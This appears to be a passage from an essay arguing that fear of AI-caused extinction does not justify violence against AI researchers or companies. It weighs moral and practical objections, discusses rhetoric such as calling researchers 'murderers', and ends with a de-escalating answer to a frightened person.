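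Many people in these circles accept moral constraints. Goedecke, who has read LessWrong for years and is torn about AI risk, calls himself a deontologist, not a utilitarian. *Terrorism is bad actually* treats the deontological objection as too obvious to need defending. Effective altruism attracts utilitarians, so the worry applies to some people, but not to everyone who fears extinction.

The same essay also gives a reason that a utilitarian can accept. Almost everyone thinks their own cause is the most important one, and a few of them are right. If they all used force, the strongest would win, whether or not they were right. Under the rule of law, a weak person can sue a large corporation or the government and have a good chance of winning if the facts support them. A small movement with an unusual scientific claim has no hope of winning by force, so it needs more than most a system that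 gives it some chance of winning by argument.

Dossier asked what happens if democracy is too slow. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked Yudkowsky much the same thing, and another reader replied that, from his perspective, the result would be extinction, hopefully with some dignity. That answer is bleak but consistent. Dossier assumes that a person who has run out of lawful options must have an unlawful one that would work.

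### What the charge leaves out

Nobody can get from "AI may kill everyone" to "I should attack somebody" without assuming a good deal more. A commenter on the LessWrong note listed three of the missing premises, and the moral objections and the comparison with peaceful work add two more:

- The violence within this person's power would change whether disaster comes, or at least when.
- The people they could reach have real influence over it.
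- No backlash would make disaster likelier.
- Nothing peaceful would achieve as much.
- No moral constraint forbids the attack.

A sincere believer in extinction risk can reject any of these claims. The commenter estimated a less than 1% chance that AI development would stop if every frontier company lost all its top executives, and a more than 50% chance that such violence would set back the effort to reduce the risk. These are guesses, but someone who accepts them has no reason to attack anybody, however likely they think extinction is.

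Yudkowsky draws a comparison with 1945, when many people expected that if every country got nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them and kill their families. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they believed this, because that would not have stopped countries from wanting the bomb. Some of them worked on treaties instead, and nobody now says they must have been pretending.

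Refusing violence is also very weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose that 99.99% of sincere believers never attack anyone, and that no pretender does either. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a speaker is sincere should lower that figure to 49.9975% on learning that the speaker is peaceful. Peacefulness would be strong evidence of insincerity only if sincere believers were usually violent, which is what the critic has to prove.

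Better evidence comes from what people have said and given up. Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky has published warnings about superintelligence since at least 2008, when there was little to gain from them. He also explains that someone who fears extinction might work at an AI company because they think a superintelligence with good values is humanity's only long-term protection, and that if somebody is going to build one, it should be somebody careful. That reasoning may be badly wrong, but it shows that the belief alone does little to determine what a person does. People with the same fear campaign for a ban, study safety or help to build the technology.

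The charge is fairer when it concerns lawful acts. One post in Mowshowitz's collection mocks people who reject attacks on researchers as ineffective while paying AI companies $200 a month. It is reasonable to ask why someone who expects to die from AI has never even written to a legislator. The reason may be ordinary human weakness, since many people smoke despite believing that smoking kills.

Some critics go further and treat the belief's danger as a reason to think it false, much as the frightened friend on LessWrong did. Yudkowsky ridicules this by imagining laws of physics that prevent anything from being true if somebody could use it to argue for violence. A belief's consequences don't make it false, though they can be a reason to examine it carefully, especially when similar beliefs have led to killings before.

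### "It would not work" or "it is wrong"?

People who fear AI and reject violence disagree about how to say so. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky puts the practical reply first: "It would not work." He reasons that this answers all critics, while saying that people on his side have morals would convince only some of them.

Some readers were not satisfied and asked whether he would approve of terrorism if it did work. According to one commenter, he replied that he had said no such thing and linked to his 2008 essay on why ends don't justify means among humans.

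Mowshowitz makes both the moral and the practical objection, writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He also defends people who mention only the practical one. He argues that they focus on it because it is less obvious, while nearly everybody already agrees that murder is wrong. He thinks it is absurd to treat someone as a secret supporter of violence because they gave one good reason against it and left out another.

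The commenter who reported Yudkowsky's reply was still "confused and dissatisfied". Most people expect a plain statement that terrorism is wrong. When they hear a long argument about its effectiveness, or unfamiliar words such as "deontology", they suspect that the speaker could talk themselves into anything. The commenter wanted an account that connected the plain statement to its reasons, and sketched one based on people's need to trust each other, even at the end of the world and perhaps especially then. But the commenter said they weren't confident that ordinary morality holds up in every extreme case.

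One reader of *Terrorism is bad actually* argued that the record of failure looks worse than it was because people later call successful terrorists liberators. Another commenter treated the moral reason against terrorism as the only real one. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that "violence does nothing" and "violence does less good than peaceful work" are different claims. The second is easier to defend, and a suspicious reader who catches someone overstating the case with the first may stop trusting the rest of the argument.

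The better answer depends on the audience. If a guard at an AI company hears only that violence would not work, he learns that his safety depends on a stranger's estimate of how easily the company could replace him. He needs to hear that attacking him would be wrong. A legislator deciding whether to meet a campaign group also needs to hear that violence is wrong, because a legislator may mistake a long calculation for hesitation.

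A person tempted by violence may believe that the stakes override the moral argument against it. They can check the practical argument, which is that violence would not work. It can also relieve the feeling that by staying peaceful they are letting everyone die. But if they rely on that argument alone, they may look for a plan that would work, and they would be the judge of whether they had found one.

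In general, it seems best to answer first that violence is wrong and then that it would make things worse. The moral answer doesn't depend on a forecast, and the practical one gives a frightened person a reason they can test for themselves. Neither will satisfy somebody who is only taunting, but both are still worth giving once for other readers.

### Who is to blame for frightening people?

After the attack on his home, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* replied that he and other AI executives had spent a decade talking about AI in the same terms. In 2015 he had said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When Chris Lehane of OpenAI criticised "doomers" for failing to see AI's benefits, Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replied similarly, quoting Altman's remark, also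 from 2015, that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world".

According to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), the document that police say they found on the accused man also quoted a phrase from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and cited his estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. The article doesn't hold Amodei responsible, but argues that mainstream talk about AI safety can feed extremism once people strip out the nuance. If being quoted in such a document made someone guilty, Amodei would share the blame for an attack on a rival's home.

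A speaker can still make violence a little more likely without being to blame for it, so the choice of words matters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary ethical rules no longer apply. She especially wants AI companies' leaders to be open about the dangers while basing what they say on facts instead of fear. The mechanism is plausible, and extremist movements such as Islamic State have used it. However, she also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attack anybody. Many of those people presumably expect God to end the world and see no reason to prevent it, so the comparison with AI is loose. A harder problem is that an engineer who calmly reports a 10% chance of extinction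 has followed Abrams's advice and will still scare people.

Mowshowitz offers more specific guidance to people on his own side. He asks them to stop:

- calling people "evil", "murderers", "mass murderers" or "child murderers"
- asking "what did you expect?" after an attack
- saying that AI companies brought an attack on themselves
- calling violence the inevitable result of a failure to stop those companies

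He wants them to drop these phrases even if they think the phrases are accurate. He defends several alarming claims if the speaker believes them, including stating a probability of extinction, calling the most capable AI systems weapons of mass destruction, and saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. He describes the last claim as a statement of cause and effect that assigns no moral blame. He admits he could be wrong about particular phrases.

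The division is good because the phrases on the first list explain little about the danger but strongly suggest what someone may do about it. Other people can test the claim "This system could kill everyone." The word "murderer" implies that the person intends to kill and is therefore liable to defensive force, which a would-be attacker needs to establish and usually can't.

Some in the community think this kind of restraint goes too far, and others think it doesn't go far enough. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that people who expect to be enemies stop looking for agreements that would benefit both sides, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Its example is a post in which Yudkowsky told the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, that AI executives would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The author thinks people should sometimes leave such things unsaid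 even when they are true.

Several commenters disagreed. One compared AI developers to a mad scientist who experiments on people without their consent, and said nobody should look for a compromise with such a person. Another warned that if campaigners can't bring themselves to call the builders of a lethal machine enemies, nobody will believe they are really afraid. This is the charge of inconsistency again, but it comes from people who share the fear, and the test of sincerity is harsh words instead of violence. It fails for the same reason, since a person can be terrified and still choose the words most likely to persuade.

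The most useful suggestion in that discussion was to condemn people's actions without condemning their character. Researchers who hear that their project endangers everyone can leave it, but if they hear that they are evil, they may decide that they have nothing left to lose or that their critics want them dead. Another commenter added that calling researchers evil drives away the ones campaigners most need to convince.

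### When caution becomes censorship

Some critics want much more than a change of tone. One person quoted by Mowshowitz wrote that anyone promoting the idea of AI ending humanity was contributing to violence and had to stop, but she gave no argument that the idea was false. Another post in his collection points out that this attitude implies either that no new technology could ever threaten humanity's existence, or that one could and nobody would be allowed to mention it.

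Critics often call warnings about extinction risk "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes an attack by some unknown person more likely without asking for one. Mowshowitz quotes a writer who objects that nobody can disprove the accusation, and that American politicians of both parties have used it against ordinary criticism. Yudkowsky accepts that a movement's leaders have a duty to tell their followers to behave, but thinks it would be foolish to let any disturbed person decide what a society may discuss.

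Some invented numbers show how silence could lose more lives than it saves. Suppose frank public warnings make it one percentage point more likely that governments agree to halve a 10% risk of extinction. The warnings then lower the risk by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 percentage points, which saves 4.15 million expected lives. Suppose they also add a 5% chance of an attack whose backlash raises the risk by 0.1 points. That adds 0.005 points to the risk, or 415,000 expected deaths, so silence would lose ten times as many expected lives as it saved. But if the warnings would persuade governments just as well without the word "murderer", and would carry only a 1% chance of provoking an attack, then dropping the word saves 332,000 expected lives.

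People should also take more care over a claim if someone could get hurt should it turn out to be false. A campaigner who says that an executive knowingly hid a lethal danger ought to have checked that it is true. The same duty applies to people who tell frightened strangers that anyone who sincerely believed in extinction risk would be bombing data centres. Yudkowsky advises young people who hear this to notice that it is a taunt, and that people who taunt others into a fight usually expect to gain from it. Some of the people who say it probably haven't thought that far ahead, and at least one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point he was, though a person in despair might not recognise it as a joke.

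### Threats against critics of AI

People who want faster AI have made threats too. Mowshowitz reproduces a post in which Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, said that an investor had called for violence against him. Mowshowitz also reports threats based on the idea that AI will cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. The argument for attacking AI companies uses the same reasoning and also calls its opponents murderers.

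These threats show how strange premise 1 is. About 60 million people die every year, and some enthusiasts sincerely believe superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths. On their view, a campaign that delays it by one year would let tens of millions of people die. Nearly all of these enthusiasts do not harm or threaten the campaigners, yet nobody says they must be lying about their hopes for medicine. Critics who accept that an optimist can believe in enormous stakes and still obey the law should accept the same of a pessimist.

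### Answering someone who means it

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends condemning anti-technology violence while engaging constructively with legitimate grievances. In a conversation with one frightened person, that means refusing the conclusion without mocking the fear. An answer might go like this:

Believing that AI could cause human extinction does not commit a person to violence. The danger may be real, but AI researchers have families and lives of their own, and being afraid gives nobody the right to decide that they should die. An attack wouldn't save anyone, either. The expected-value calculation includes how terrible extinction would be but leaves out what an attack would change. Companies would replace whatever they lost, and the people who could pass a law or sign a treaty would have a reason to stop listening. Someone who thinks we have only a small chance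 left has good reason not to damage it. They can write to their representative, join a peaceful protest, or give time or money to people working on the problem, though this may not be enough. They don't have to carry the fear alone, and it can help to talk to someone who isn't reading the same things every night. Anyone thinking about hurting others or themselves needs help right away, and can start by telling someone.
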